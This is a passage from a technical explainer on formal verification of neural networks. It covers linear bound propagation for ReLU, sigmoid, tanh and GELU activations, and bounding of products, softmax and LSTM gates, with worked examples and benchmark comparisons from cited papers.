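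To compute an upper bound, the verifier replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. For a lower bound, it swaps the two. It substitutes back to the inputs for hidden neurons as well as outputs, because it needs pre-activation bounds for each unstable ReLU before it can draw that ReLU's lines.

Back-substitution slows the growth of the error because it carries out all the affine steps exactly, whereas a box loses information at every affine layer. The remaining error comes from the gap between the lines and the ReLU's graph at each unstable neuron. This error still accumulates because the verifier draws each pair of lines over an interval that it computed from earlier, imperfect lines.

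According to Singh and colleagues, bounding one neuron by substitution takes on the order of n²L operations in a network with L layers of at most n neurons each. A user can save time by stopping the substitution a few layers back and using interval bounds there. Luna also has a faster mode that uses plain interval bounds for all hidden neurons and makes only the final backward pass, but its results are looser.

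### Choosing the lower slope

DeepPoly chooses between the lower lines y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, but any line y ≥ αx with α between 0 and 1 is sound. The best slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs. How the rest of the network uses the neuron's output determines which inputs matter.

Take a ReLU whose input x ranges over [−1, 1], and three possible outputs that use it. The smallest value of each is 0. Back-substitution gives these lower limits:

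| Output | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| ReLU(x) − ½x | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| ReLU(x) − x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Each slope is exact for one output and too loose for the other two, so no fixed slope is best for every network, or even for every output of one network. Minimizing the enclosure's area doesn't give the right slope either, because the area changes linearly with α. The minimum is therefore at α = 0 or 1, except when u = −l, as here, where every α gives the same area. DeepPoly then uses α = 0, which is exact only for the first output, while DeepZ's band has slope ½ and is exact for the second.

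α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced under the name "optimized LiRPA", treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. It begins with the slopes that a simple rule suggests and runs a full backward pass, which gives an output limit that depends on all of them. It then computes the gradient of that limit, moves each slope a little in the direction that tightens it, resets any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearest end, and repeats. Every set of slopes along the way gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop whenever it likes. In the description in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, DeepPoly is the special case with no optimisation steps. Luna keeps separate slopes for the lower and upper output limits, because the slope that helps one may hurt the other.

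If the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, the best slopes give the same output bound as a linear program with triangles, though gradient descent may not find them. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than the linear program because it also improves the pre-activation bounds. The slopes in early layers affect the bounds of later layers, so adjusting them shrinks the later triangles. The linear program must treat those bounds as fixed, since making them variables would make the problem non-linear. In one of their examples, α-CROWN gave a tighter bound than the original linear program well within 200 steps, and a new linear program built from the improved bounds was slightly tighter still. They also report that the optimisation runs ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

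Optimising slopes doesn't help with the maximum of two numbers, though. In f = x₂ + c, the neuron c has a positive coefficient, so the upper bound on f depends only on the neuron's upper line, whose slope is fixed. α-CROWN therefore also returns 1.5, and it returns the same bounds as DeepPoly for the longer chains.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of remaining error geometric loss. It comes from replacing the true set of pre-activations with a larger, simpler one. Functional loss, by contrast, comes from bounding the ReLUs loosely over that simpler set. The paper shows that α-CROWN has no functional loss at a layer. Given only an interval for each pre-activation, its best linear bound has the same minimum over the box formed by those intervals as the ReLU expression itself.

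In the example, the pairs (a, x₂) fill a parallelogram that takes up half of the box [−1, 1] × [0, 1]. The box also contains (1, 1), where x₂ + ReLU(a) = 2, although reaching that point would require x₁ = 2. Any linear upper bound that holds over the whole box must be at least 2 at (1, 1) and at least 1 at (−1, 1), so it must be at least 1.5 at their midpoint, (0, 1). The inputs x₁ = x₂ = 1 produce that midpoint, so a verifier whose linear bound must hold over the whole box can't prove an upper bound below 1.5.

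Geometric loss is worse when the input region is round, because the box around an n-dimensional ball reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does. Chiu and colleagues built a verifier for such regions that keeps the slanted shape an affine layer produces and adjusts its linear bounds to fit it. On five image networks, the verifier improved certified accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly and proved robust) by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

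## Why are sigmoid, tanh and other smooth activations harder to enclose?

Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid or tanh neuron loses some precision whenever its input can vary, because its graph is never straight. Both graphs are also convex to the left of 0, where they get steeper, and concave to the right, where they flatten out, so the lines that fit best depend on where the input interval lies.

### Tangents and chords

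Let s be the activation function and s′(x) its slope at x. The tangent at x is the straight line through (x, s(x)) with slope s′(x). The chord of an interval [l, u] joins the points on the graph at l and u, so its slope is k = (s(u) − s(l))/(u − l). On [l, u], a convex curve lies above its tangents and below its chord, and a concave curve does the opposite.

For an S-shaped function, a verifier can find out which lines are sound by comparing k with the slopes at the two ends. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, use three cases:

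- If s′(l) < k < s′(u), the interval lies wholly or mostly on the convex side. The chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line.
- If s′(u) < k < s′(l), the interval lies wholly or mostly on the concave side. The chord is the lower line and a tangent is the upper line.
- If k is larger than both end slopes, the interval reaches well to both sides of 0. The chord crosses the curve, so both lines have to be tangents.

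For tanh, the interval [−1, 0.2] belongs to the first case even though it extends past 0, while [−1, 1] belongs to the third.

When the chord is sound, it is the best line on its side. The tangent leaves a choice, because many points of contact give a sound line. On [−1, 1], the upper line has to touch tanh on the concave side and still pass above the left end of the graph. The steepest line that does both passes exactly through the left end, (l, s(l)), and touches the curve at a point d where

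s(d) − s(l) = s′(d)(d − l).

Here d appears both inside and outside the function s, and nobody can rearrange the equation into a simple formula for d, so verifiers search for it numerically. For tanh on [−1, 1], d is about 0.46 and the line has slope 0.82. Any error in the search must be to the right of d, where a slightly shifted tangent is still sound. A tangent slightly to the left of d passes below the graph at l, and a verifier that used it could "prove" something false.

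### The DeepZ rule, worked for tanh

DeepZ avoids the search by giving both lines the same slope, the smaller of the two end slopes:

λ = min(s′(l), s′(u))

The upper line passes through (u, s(u)) and the lower line through (l, s(l)). An S-shaped curve is steepest at 0 and flattens in both directions, so nowhere on the interval is its slope less than λ. The difference s(x) − λx therefore never decreases. It is smallest at l and largest at u, which makes both lines sound. As a zonotope expression, with a new error term e,

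y = λx + c + μe,

where c = ½(s(u) + s(l) − λ(u + l)) is the height of the band's centre line at x = 0, and

μ = ½(s(u) − s(l) − λ(u − l))

is half the height of the band. As with ReLU, the μe part is the loss.

On [−1, 1], tanh has end values of ±0.762 and a slope of 0.420 at both ends. This gives μ = ½(1.523 − 0.840) = 0.34, so y = 0.42x + 0.34e. The table compares μ for tanh and for a ReLU over the same interval.

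| Input interval | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| [−0.1, 0.1] | 0.0007 | 0.025 |
| [0, 1] | 0.17 | 0 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.03 | 0 |

On [−2, 2] the slope falls to 0.07 and the expression becomes y = 0.07x + 0.82e. This zonotope is hardly better than a plain box, which would allow y to vary by 0.96 either way. It keeps almost none of the connection between the neuron's input and its output, so later layers can cancel little of the variation in y.

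Cutting the interval reduces the error for tanh, but no finite number of cuts removes it, whereas a single cut at 0 makes a ReLU exact. Cutting [−1, 1] at 0 gives two halves with μ = 0.17 each, and then cutting [0, 1] at 0.5 gives pieces with μ = 0.03 and 0.04.

Smooth functions are not always worse than ReLU, as the third row of the table shows. Over a short interval a smooth curve is almost straight, and μ shrinks roughly with the square of the width (faster near 0, where tanh has almost no curvature). An unstable ReLU has a kink inside the interval however short it is, so its μ shrinks only in proportion to the width. On intervals centred at 0, tanh loses less than ReLU up to about [−0.75, 0.75]. However, most short intervals don't contain 0, and ReLU loses nothing on those.

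DeepPoly can give its two bounding lines different slopes. When the interval lies on one side of 0, it uses the chord as one line and keeps DeepZ's line as the other. On [0, 1], this gives a triangle with half the area of DeepZ's band.

### The tightest lines for a neuron may be wrong for the network

Suppose a network consists of one tanh neuron with input x in [0, 1], and we want to verify that its output never exceeds 0.8. This property holds, because the largest output is tanh(1), which is about 0.762. Tanh is concave on this interval, so any tangent to the curve there is a sound upper bound.

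The tangent at the midpoint, x = 0.5, leaves the least area between the upper line and the curve. The area under a straight line over an interval is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, and no sound upper line can be lower there than the curve. But at x = 1 this tangent has height 0.855, so the proof fails. The tangent at x = 1 leaves about four times as much area above the curve, but its highest point on the interval is 0.762, the true maximum, so the proof succeeds.

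The ranking of the tangents reverses for the output tanh(x) − x, whose largest value on the same interval is 0. The tangent at 1 gives an upper bound of 0.34, the midpoint tangent gives 0.07, and the tangent at 0 gives the exact maximum of 0.

By 2022, several verifiers for sigmoid networks defined the tightest lines differently. VeriNet minimised the area between its lines, while DeepCert used parallel lines in some cases. Zhang and colleagues compared these two and a third tool, RobustVerifier, on 20 sigmoid networks, recording the largest ε each tool could certify for each of 100 images per network. VeriNet had the best average on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven. They then followed VeriNet's and DeepCert's intervals through two five-layer networks, one where each tool had the better average. In both networks, the intervals of the tool with the better average became narrower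 than the other's over successive layers.

They also give a small example in which lines closer to the curve fail to prove a property that looser lines can prove. The network has two inputs in [−1, 1] and two sigmoid neurons, each with input range [−2, 2], and the property is that one output always exceeds the other. The lines closest to the sigmoid bound the difference between the outputs to [−0.079, 6.073], which includes negative values and so doesn't prove the property. Tangents at the two ends of each interval are much further from the curve, but they give [0.177, 5.817], which proves it. The best combination uses close lines for some bounds and end tangents for others, and gives [0.307, 5.693].

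Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed judging lines by the output limits they produce for the whole network, a criterion called network-wise tightness. Finding the best lines by this criterion is a non-convex optimisation problem when the network has two or more hidden layers, because the lines chosen in one layer determine the intervals over which the next layer's lines must hold. Zhang and colleagues solved two easier cases.

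With one hidden layer, the intervals depend only on the input region, and gradient descent can search for the best points of contact. On one small convolutional sigmoid network for MNIST handwritten digits, this search raised the average certified ε from 0.044 with DeepCert to 0.071.

For deeper networks, the NeWise rule makes the upper line exact at u and the lower line exact at l. It is provably the network-wise tightest if every weight after the first layer is non-negative and each input pushes all first-layer neurons in the same direction. In such a network, all neurons reach their maximum at the same corner of the input region, where NeWise's upper lines are exact. But when all neurons peak together, plain interval arithmetic also gives the exact range of each output, so the theorem covers an unusually easy case.

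On all 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, NeWise certified a larger average ε than the other tools, beating DeepCert by 2% to 65%. The paper's headline improvement of 251% is in the standard deviation of the certified ε across images, on tanh networks. The largest improvement in an average was 208%. Results were mixed on ordinary networks, which have weights of both signs. NeWise beat DeepCert by 0.6% to 36% on 11 convolutional networks, but on nine fully connected ones its average ε was 5% to 12% smaller than those of DeepCert and VeriNet. No fixed rule in the comparison was best on every network, and the same difficulty arises in choosing the lower slope of a ReLU.

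### Lines with adjustable slopes

α-CROWN deals with that difficulty for ReLU by tuning the lower slope, and every slope between 0 and 1 is sound. A sigmoid's line, however, has to move up or down whenever its slope changes, or it will cut through the curve.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2025), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derived a formula for that movement. The sigmoid's slope equals α at the two points t and −t, where

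t = arccosh(1/(2α) − 1).

The upper line touches the curve at t, so it is αx + s(t) − αt. The lower line touches at −t, so it is αx + s(−t) + αt. For α = 0.2, t is 0.96 and the lines are 0.2x + 0.53 and 0.2x + 0.47. As α changes, the point where each line touches the curve moves smoothly, and gradient descent can adjust the line without checking soundness at every step.

The slope must still stay within limits that depend on the interval. For an upper line in the third case above, the shallowest useful slope is the curve's slope at u, and the steepest is that of the tangent through the left end. The α-sig method computes the steepest slopes numerically once, before optimisation starts, and afterwards resets any slope that leaves its range. If the chord is sound, its slope is fixed, so α-sig tunes nothing on that side.

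α-sig and α-CROWN were compared on networks with random weights and four sigmoid layers of 5 to 1,000 neurons, with 300 steps for each method. In one set of tests, α-sig's bounds ranged from 14.6% tighter to 31.8% looser than α-CROWN's. With 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, they were always tighter, but by at most about 1%. α-sig ran 8 to 360 times faster.

Chevalier and colleagues attribute the losses to the pre-activation bounds, because they gave α-sig only loose interval bounds, while α-CROWN computed better ones. The tightest possible lines over an interval that is too wide can be worse than ordinary lines over a tighter one. Results on random networks are also weak evidence of how the method performs on trained ones.

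A more general method followed in June 2026. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, choose the slope m first and then shift the line up until it clears the curve. For an activation function f, the required offset is

b(m) = the largest value of f(x) − mx for x in [l, u].

For any slope m, let b(m) be the largest value of f(x) − mx on the input interval, where f is the activation. The line mx + b(m) is then a sound upper bound on f, and using the smallest value instead gives a sound lower bound. For the sigmoid, tanh and ELU (x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 otherwise), the largest value occurs at an end of the interval or at one of a few points given by a formula. For tanh, those points are ±arctanh(√(1 − m)).

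For tanh on [−1, 1] with m = 0.5, the formula gives x = ±0.88. The difference tanh(x) − 0.5x is 0.266 at 0.88, 0.262 at 1, and negative at −0.88 and −1, so the upper line is 0.5x + 0.266. The verifier finds this line by comparing four values, without solving for a tangent through an endpoint.

Some sound slopes are still useless because another sound line is tighter. With m = 1, the left end determines the offset, and the line x + 0.238 is higher than the tangent through that end everywhere else on the interval. Kern and colleagues restrict m to the range of slopes found on the convex hull of the graph and prove that this never excludes a better line. In the example, this range is 0.42 to 0.82 for the upper line. The restriction can also help the optimisation. When they allowed a wider range of slopes on one set of networks, the number of images certified with an activation called LogLog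 fell from 32 to 25.

On two digit-recognition networks from the DeepZ and DeepPoly benchmark suite, each with six layers of 500 neurons, SLiR certified 33 of 100 images with sigmoid and 21 with tanh at ε = 8/255. α-CROWN, which has hand-made rules for both functions, certified 33 and 20 in less time. SLiR's shifting method therefore offers almost no gain in precision on these functions, and is mainly useful for functions that have no hand-made rule.

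### GELU, Swish and functions without hand-made rules

Many recent networks use GELU or Swish instead of ReLU or an S-shaped activation. GELU, used in BERT and the first GPT, is x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Swish, used in LLaMA and some image detectors, is x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. Both look like a ReLU with a rounded bend, but they dip below 0 for negative inputs and approach 0 again as the input becomes more negative. GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 at about x = −0.75. It is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside that interval, so its curvature changes sign twice and the three cases for S-shaped functions don't cover it.

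A verifier without a rule for a particular activation can break it into simpler operations. Mish, for example, is x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), which contains an exponential, a logarithm, a tanh and a product. But enclosing each operation separately loses the relations between them, just as a box verifier loses the relation between 2x and x when it bounds 2x − x. Breaking up the activation also makes the network effectively deeper.

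For functions where no formula gives the critical points, SLiR replaces the curve with two sound piecewise-linear envelopes, one above and one below. It needs only a limit on how steep the function can be to build them. For example, if f(0) = 1 and the slope never exceeds 2 in absolute value, then f(0.1) is at least 0.8. With enough sample points, bounds like this enclose the whole curve closely. SLiR builds the envelopes once and then shifts lines against them at each optimisation step. This takes little computation because the extreme values of a piecewise-linear function occur at the ends of its pieces.

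Kern and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks with different activation functions. They used 100 images from MNIST with ε = 8/255 and 100 from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, with ε = 1/255. They also attacked every image, and the number of images on which the attack failed is an upper limit on how many a verifier could certify.

| Activation | MNIST: attack failed | MNIST: α-CROWN certified | MNIST: SLiR certified | CIFAR10: attack failed | CIFAR10: SLiR certified |
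|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 75 | 60 | 21 |
| Swish | 86 | 47 | 76 | 61 | 23 |
| Mish | 92 | 6 | 66 | 60 | 20 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 9 | 86 | 56 | 0 |
| LogLog | 85 | error | 32 | 39 | 28 |
| AtanSq | 88 | 3 | 25 | 59 | 16 |

(LiSHT is x·tanh(x), LogLog is 1 − e^(−eˣ), and AtanSq is arctan(x)² − x.)

The difference is small for GELU, for which α-CROWN has a hand-made rule, and very large for Mish, which α-CROWN breaks into parts. So a large share of α-CROWN's failures on these networks came from how it enclosed the function. SLiR also fails to certify many images. On MNIST, the attack failed on more than 50 images that SLiR could not certify for LogLog and AtanSq. On CIFAR10, SLiR certified no images for LiSHT, although LiSHT had the best result on MNIST. Some of these uncertified images may not be robust.

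Another way to avoid hand-made rules is to have a language model write them. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, asked models including GPT-5 to write abstract transformers in ConstraintFlow, a small language designed for them. A parser checks each candidate for errors, and a second model repairs the ones it can. A checker built on the Z3 solver then tries to prove the rule sound for every possible input shape. If it finds a counterexample instead, the system measures how badly the rule violates soundness at sampled points. The system adds the best unsound candidate and its counterexample to the next prompt, and repeats until a rule passes or the attempts run out.

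This worked well for activations made of straight pieces. HardSigmoid is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. According to the paper, it had no sound DeepPoly rule before, and GPT-5 wrote one without needing counterexamples. For ReLU and HardTanh, which already had hand-written rules, the machine-written versions certified the same share of images.

The guarantee is weaker for the smooth functions. The Z3-based checker can't handle GELU, ELU or the sigmoid, so Gu and colleagues checked the rules for these functions by hand, and the GELU rule contains a mistake. It gives the output the interval from GELU(l) to GELU(u), as if GELU always increased. For inputs in [−2, 1] this interval is [−0.05, 0.84], which leaves out the true minimum of −0.17. The rule's two straight lines are sound, so the error affects a result only where the verifier uses the interval, but the rule as a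 whole is not a sound transformer.

Sound rules can also be very imprecise. When the input interval contains 0, the machine-written sigmoid rule uses the constant lines 0 and 1 as bounds. For inputs in [−0.1, 0.1], the sigmoid varies by only 0.05, so the gap between the lines is 20 times larger than that variation. The ELU rule uses the constant −1 as its lower line whenever the input is always negative. For inputs in [−0.1, −0.05], the output never falls below −0.10, and the line y = x is also sound and much closer.

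The measured precision varies accordingly. On MNIST networks with three layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.005, Gu and colleagues report that their rule for GELU certified 94% of correctly classified images and their rule for ELU certified 14%. They give no figure for the sigmoid. The ELU result probably reflects the rule more than the function, because SLiR certified 64 of 100 images on a larger ELU network at an ε six times as large. However, the two networks were trained differently.

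### Are smooth networks certified less often?

If smooth activations lose precision at every neuron, verifiers might certify smooth networks less often than ReLU networks of the same size. Few experiments test this directly. A fair test changes only the activation and keeps the architecture and training method fixed, though the trained weights will still differ.

Certification results for sigmoid and tanh networks show how much the weights matter. The two functions are the same curve at different scales, since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. Rescaling the affine layers turns any tanh network into a sigmoid network that computes the same function, and DeepZ returns exactly the same bounds for both. Yet at ε = 8/255, SLiR certified 33 images on the sigmoid network and 21 on the tanh network. With the one-layer method of Zhang and colleagues, an MNIST network of 100 neurons had an average certified ε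 of 0.032 with sigmoid and 0.022 with tanh. Because the curves have the same shape, these gaps must come from the trained weights. Which activation does better also varies. Among Zhang and colleagues' five-layer networks with non-negative weights, sigmoid did better on MNIST (0.0091 against 0.0032) and tanh did better on CIFAR10 (0.0462 against 0.0200).

The best available comparison of smooth functions with ReLU is in the tables of Gu and colleagues, who ran DeepPoly rules on several activations with the same architecture and standard training. Every pixel could change by up to 0.005 on MNIST, while only one pixel could change on CIFAR10, by up to 0.8.

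| Network (layers × neurons) | ReLU | GELU | HardSigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 × 1024 | 98.0% | 100% | not given |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 100% | 100% | not given |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 85.6% | 98.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR10, 4 × 100 | 78.6% | 96.3% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR10, 6 × 100 | 52.9% | 96.5% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR10, 7 × 1024 | 92.3% | 97.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR10, 9 × 200 | 75.0% | 73.6% | 100% |

GELU scored higher than ReLU on five of the seven networks, the same on one and slightly lower on one. But on CIFAR10 networks outside the table, with six layers of 500 neurons, GELU reached only 60.0% and ReLU 94.6%, though the paper labels the training of those two networks differently. The mistake in the GELU rule may also have raised some GELU scores.

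HardSigmoid makes the curvature explanation look even weaker, because it has no curved parts but its scores range from 13% to 100%. The perfect scores may be misleading, since the tables don't report how many images each network classifies correctly. A network that gave every image the same label would be certified on every image it got right, and deep networks with saturating activations are known to be hard to train.

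So the evidence at ε = 0.005 doesn't support the claim that smooth networks are certified less often. This fits the arithmetic for tanh, since a small ε tends to produce narrow pre-activation intervals, on which a smooth curve is nearly straight. Larger regions should favour ReLU more, because wide intervals make the enclosures of tanh and sigmoid more like a plain box. The results at ε = 8/255 are compatible with this, but Kern and colleagues tested no ReLU network alongside their smooth ones. They also ran no attack on the sigmoid and tanh networks, so their results don't show how many of the 67 uncertified sigmoid images are false alarms.

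## What happens when a non-linearity takes several inputs, as in attention and recurrent gates?

ReLU, tanh and GELU each take one number, so a verifier can enclose their graphs between two lines. Transformers and gated recurrent networks also multiply and divide numbers that all depend on the network's input. The graph of such an operation is a surface, which the verifier has to enclose between two planes. The numbers usually depend on each other, but the planes have to be sound for every combination of them, including those that never occur.

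### The product of two uncertain numbers

Suppose a ≤ x ≤ b and c ≤ y ≤ d. Neither x − a nor y − c is ever negative, so (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives a lower bound on xy. The other three pairs of differences work the same way. Together they give the four McCormick bounds:

- xy ≥ cx + ay − ac and xy ≥ dx + by − bd
- xy ≤ dx + ay − ad and xy ≤ cx + by − bc

Each plane touches the surface along two edges of the box and nowhere else. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the average gap between plane and surface. This average is (b − a)(d − c)/4 for all four planes, and no sound plane has a smaller one.

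For example, let q = 1 + e and k = 1 − e, where e is in [−1, 1]. The product is 1 − e², so its true range is [0, 1]. Both q and k range over [0, 2], so interval multiplication gives [0, 4]. The two upper planes are 2q and 2k. In terms of e, they are 2 + 2e and 2 − 2e, and each still reaches 4. Their average is q + k, which always equals 2, so using the average as the upper bound lowers the limit from 4 to 2.

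No plane can give an upper bound below 2 here, for the same reason as with the maximum of two numbers. A sound upper plane must be at least 0 at (0, 0) and at least 4 at the impossible point (2, 2), so it must be at least 2 at their midpoint, (1, 1). Setting e = 0 produces that midpoint, where the true product is 1.

A verifier can avoid this loss by keeping the product as a polynomial. Since e² lies in [0, 1], the expression 1 − e² gives the exact range, [0, 1]. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* with polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of error terms in each neuron's expression. These expressions can grow quickly. Multiplying two 100-term expressions gives 10,000 terms, so in deep networks the method keeps only the largest terms and encloses the rest in intervals.

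### One attention head, step by step

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or patches of an image, each represented by a vector. In an attention head, every token gets a query, a key and a value, which are all affine functions of its vector. For one token with query q, the head then computes

- a score for every token j: sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√n, where n is the length of the query,
- a weight for every token j: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials,
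- the output: the average of the values vⱼ, weighted by aⱼ.

Softmax turns scores into weights. Suppose there are two tokens, with values 11 and 10. The first score is the product qk from above, and the second is always 0. The first score's true range is [0, 1], so the first weight lies in [0.5, 0.73] and the output in [10.5, 10.73]. A verifier that bounds each operation in turn loses precision as follows.

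1. **Query times key.** With the best plane, the first score gets the range [0, 2]. A real score is often the sum of 64 such products, and their gaps add up.
2. **Exponential.** The range becomes [1, 7.39], although the true maximum is 2.72. An error that was added to the score now multiplies the exponential. Linear bounds lose more, because the chord over [0, 2] has height 4.19 at s = 1, where the curve has height 2.72.
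3. **Sum.** Adding the second exponential, which is 1, gives [2, 8.39]. The addition itself is exact, but an interval doesn't record that the sum contains the first exponential.
4. **Division.** The verifier divides the smallest numerator by the largest denominator and the largest by the smallest. The first weight gets the range [0.12, 3.69], although no weight can exceed 1.

Rearranging the formula removes most of the imprecision from the fourth step. Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), where each score appears only once, and the range shrinks to [0.5, 0.88]. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) also builds softmax from score differences, so anything the scores have in common cancels before the exponential.

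The last step multiplies the weights by the values. The second weight has the range [0.12, 0.5], and treating the two weights' ranges separately gives an output range of [6.69, 14.69]. But the weights always add up to 1, so the output is 10 plus the first weight, and its range is [10.5, 10.88]. Bounding softmax term by term loses this constraint, and the error grows with the size of the values even when they hardly differ. If the values are uncertain too, each aⱼvⱼ is another product of two dependent quantities.

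Zhang, Huang and colleagues give an example with three tokens whose attention weights lie in the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. A verifier that uses only these ranges cannot prove that the first token always gets the largest weight, because the first two weights could both be 0.5. But the weights must sum to 1, and the three lower limits already do, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest by 0.2. Few real cases are this extreme, but a verifier can add the same constraint to any set of attention weights with little extra computation.

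Most transformers also normalise each token's vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The divisor again depends on the number it divides. If a vector has two entries, one in [1, 2] and the other in [−2, −1], the first entry's distance from the mean and the standard deviation both equal half the difference between the entries. Their quotient is therefore always 1, but dividing their intervals, both [1, 2], gives [0.5, 2]. Zhang, Huang and colleagues use another identity to limit this imprecision. The squares of the n normalised entries add up to n, so no entry can exceed √(n − 1), however loose the earlier bounds are.

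### Bounding the weighted average directly

The verifier needs the weighted average, not the individual weights, so it can bound the average in one step. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum of this average when the values are fixed and each score has its own interval. If all scores but one are fixed, the average only rises or only falls as the remaining score increases, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. There are 2ᴷ such combinations for K tokens, but the minimum is always reached by setting the scores of the tokens with the smallest values to their upper ends and the other scores to their lower ends. After sorting the tokens by value, the verifier has to try only K + 1 cut-off points.

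They built this into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small digit classifiers that split each image into patches and have one attention layer. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each verifier proved robust.

| Task | Patches | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
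| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

On the two-digit task at ε = 0.03, most of CROWN's failures were false alarms caused by how it handled attention. The ten-digit results are still poor, and a better softmax rule can't improve them much, because no sound method that uses only the score intervals can be more precise than this one. Any remaining false alarms must come from information the verifier has already discarded. It no longer tracks how the scores depend on each other or on the values, and it adds up the worst cases of different tokens even if no single input produces them all.

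The improvement was smaller when ordinary layers followed the attention. One such network classified 70.8% of images correctly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. At ε = 0.02, its certified accuracy rose from 5.6% with CROWN to 14.0% when the verifier took the better of the two bounds for each class.

### Verifiers for whole transformers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues published the first verifier for transformers in 2020. Like CROWN and DeepPoly, it uses one fixed plane above and one below, in this case McCormick planes that bound each product. DeepT, which Bonaert and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses zonotopes and limits the combined size of groups of error terms, which suits perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. Its certified radii were on average 28 times larger than those of the earlier state of the art. Huang and colleagues nevertheless judge that DeepT proves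 no more than the 2020 method with full back-substitution, and that its advantage is speed. These findings may differ because the 2020 work also has a variant, CROWN-BaF, that takes less compute but gives looser bounds.

Ordinary zonotopes are poorly suited to softmax (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025, *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*). Adding linear constraints and on/off terms makes them more expressive, but computing exact bounds can then take exponential time.

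In May 2026, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to use both upper planes of a product. Call them U₁ and U₂. The tighter one at each point is

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

This is not a plane, but verifiers can already bound a ReLU. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line α(U₁ − U₂), for any α between 0 and 1, gives the sound plane (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. The 2020 method corresponds to α = 0, and in the example with q and k, α = ½ gives the limit of 2. The verifier can tune α for each product by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does for ReLU slopes. Huang and colleagues derived the same family of planes without the ReLU, by noticing that every mixture of U₁ and U₂ has the same average gap. They report that their tuned bounds verified 85% of the cases that existing methods could not.

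Liu and colleagues tested ten text classifiers that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight had between one and six layers of width 512, and their normalisation skipped the division by the standard deviation. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed language model. They perturbed the vector of a single word and used the tools to search for the largest ε that could be certified.

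With one layer, the new method certified about the same ε as CROWN-BaF. The tuned version certified an ε up to 3.6 times as large with six layers, and up to about 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT. The comparison doesn't include DeepT. On one of the two datasets, the tuning search took an average of 974 seconds for a six-layer model, while CROWN-BaF took 11.

A faster version chooses α = 0 or α = 1 with DeepPoly's area rule and reached up to 1.8 times the baseline. It isn't clear why this works. The rule compares the highest and lowest values of U₁ − U₂, and the paper's formula suggests that the verifier computes them from the same intervals that define the planes. If so, the two values are always equal and opposite, like 4 and −4 in the example, and the rule favors neither plane.

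### Recurrent gates

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. In an LSTM, the best-known gated type, the state has two parts, c and h, and each step computes

c = f·c_old + i·g
h = o·tanh(c)

The gates f, i and o are sigmoids of affine functions of the new input and the previous h, and g is a tanh of such a function. A verifier therefore has to enclose surfaces such as sigmoid(x)·tanh(y).

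For x and y in [−1, 1], this surface has height 0.56 at (1, 1) and −0.20 at (−1, −1). A sound upper plane must be on or above both points, so its height at the centre of the box is at least their average, 0.18. The surface's height there is 0. Similarly, the other two corners require a sound lower plane to be at or below −0.18 at the centre. The two planes are therefore at least 0.35 apart there, while the function's range has width 1.11.

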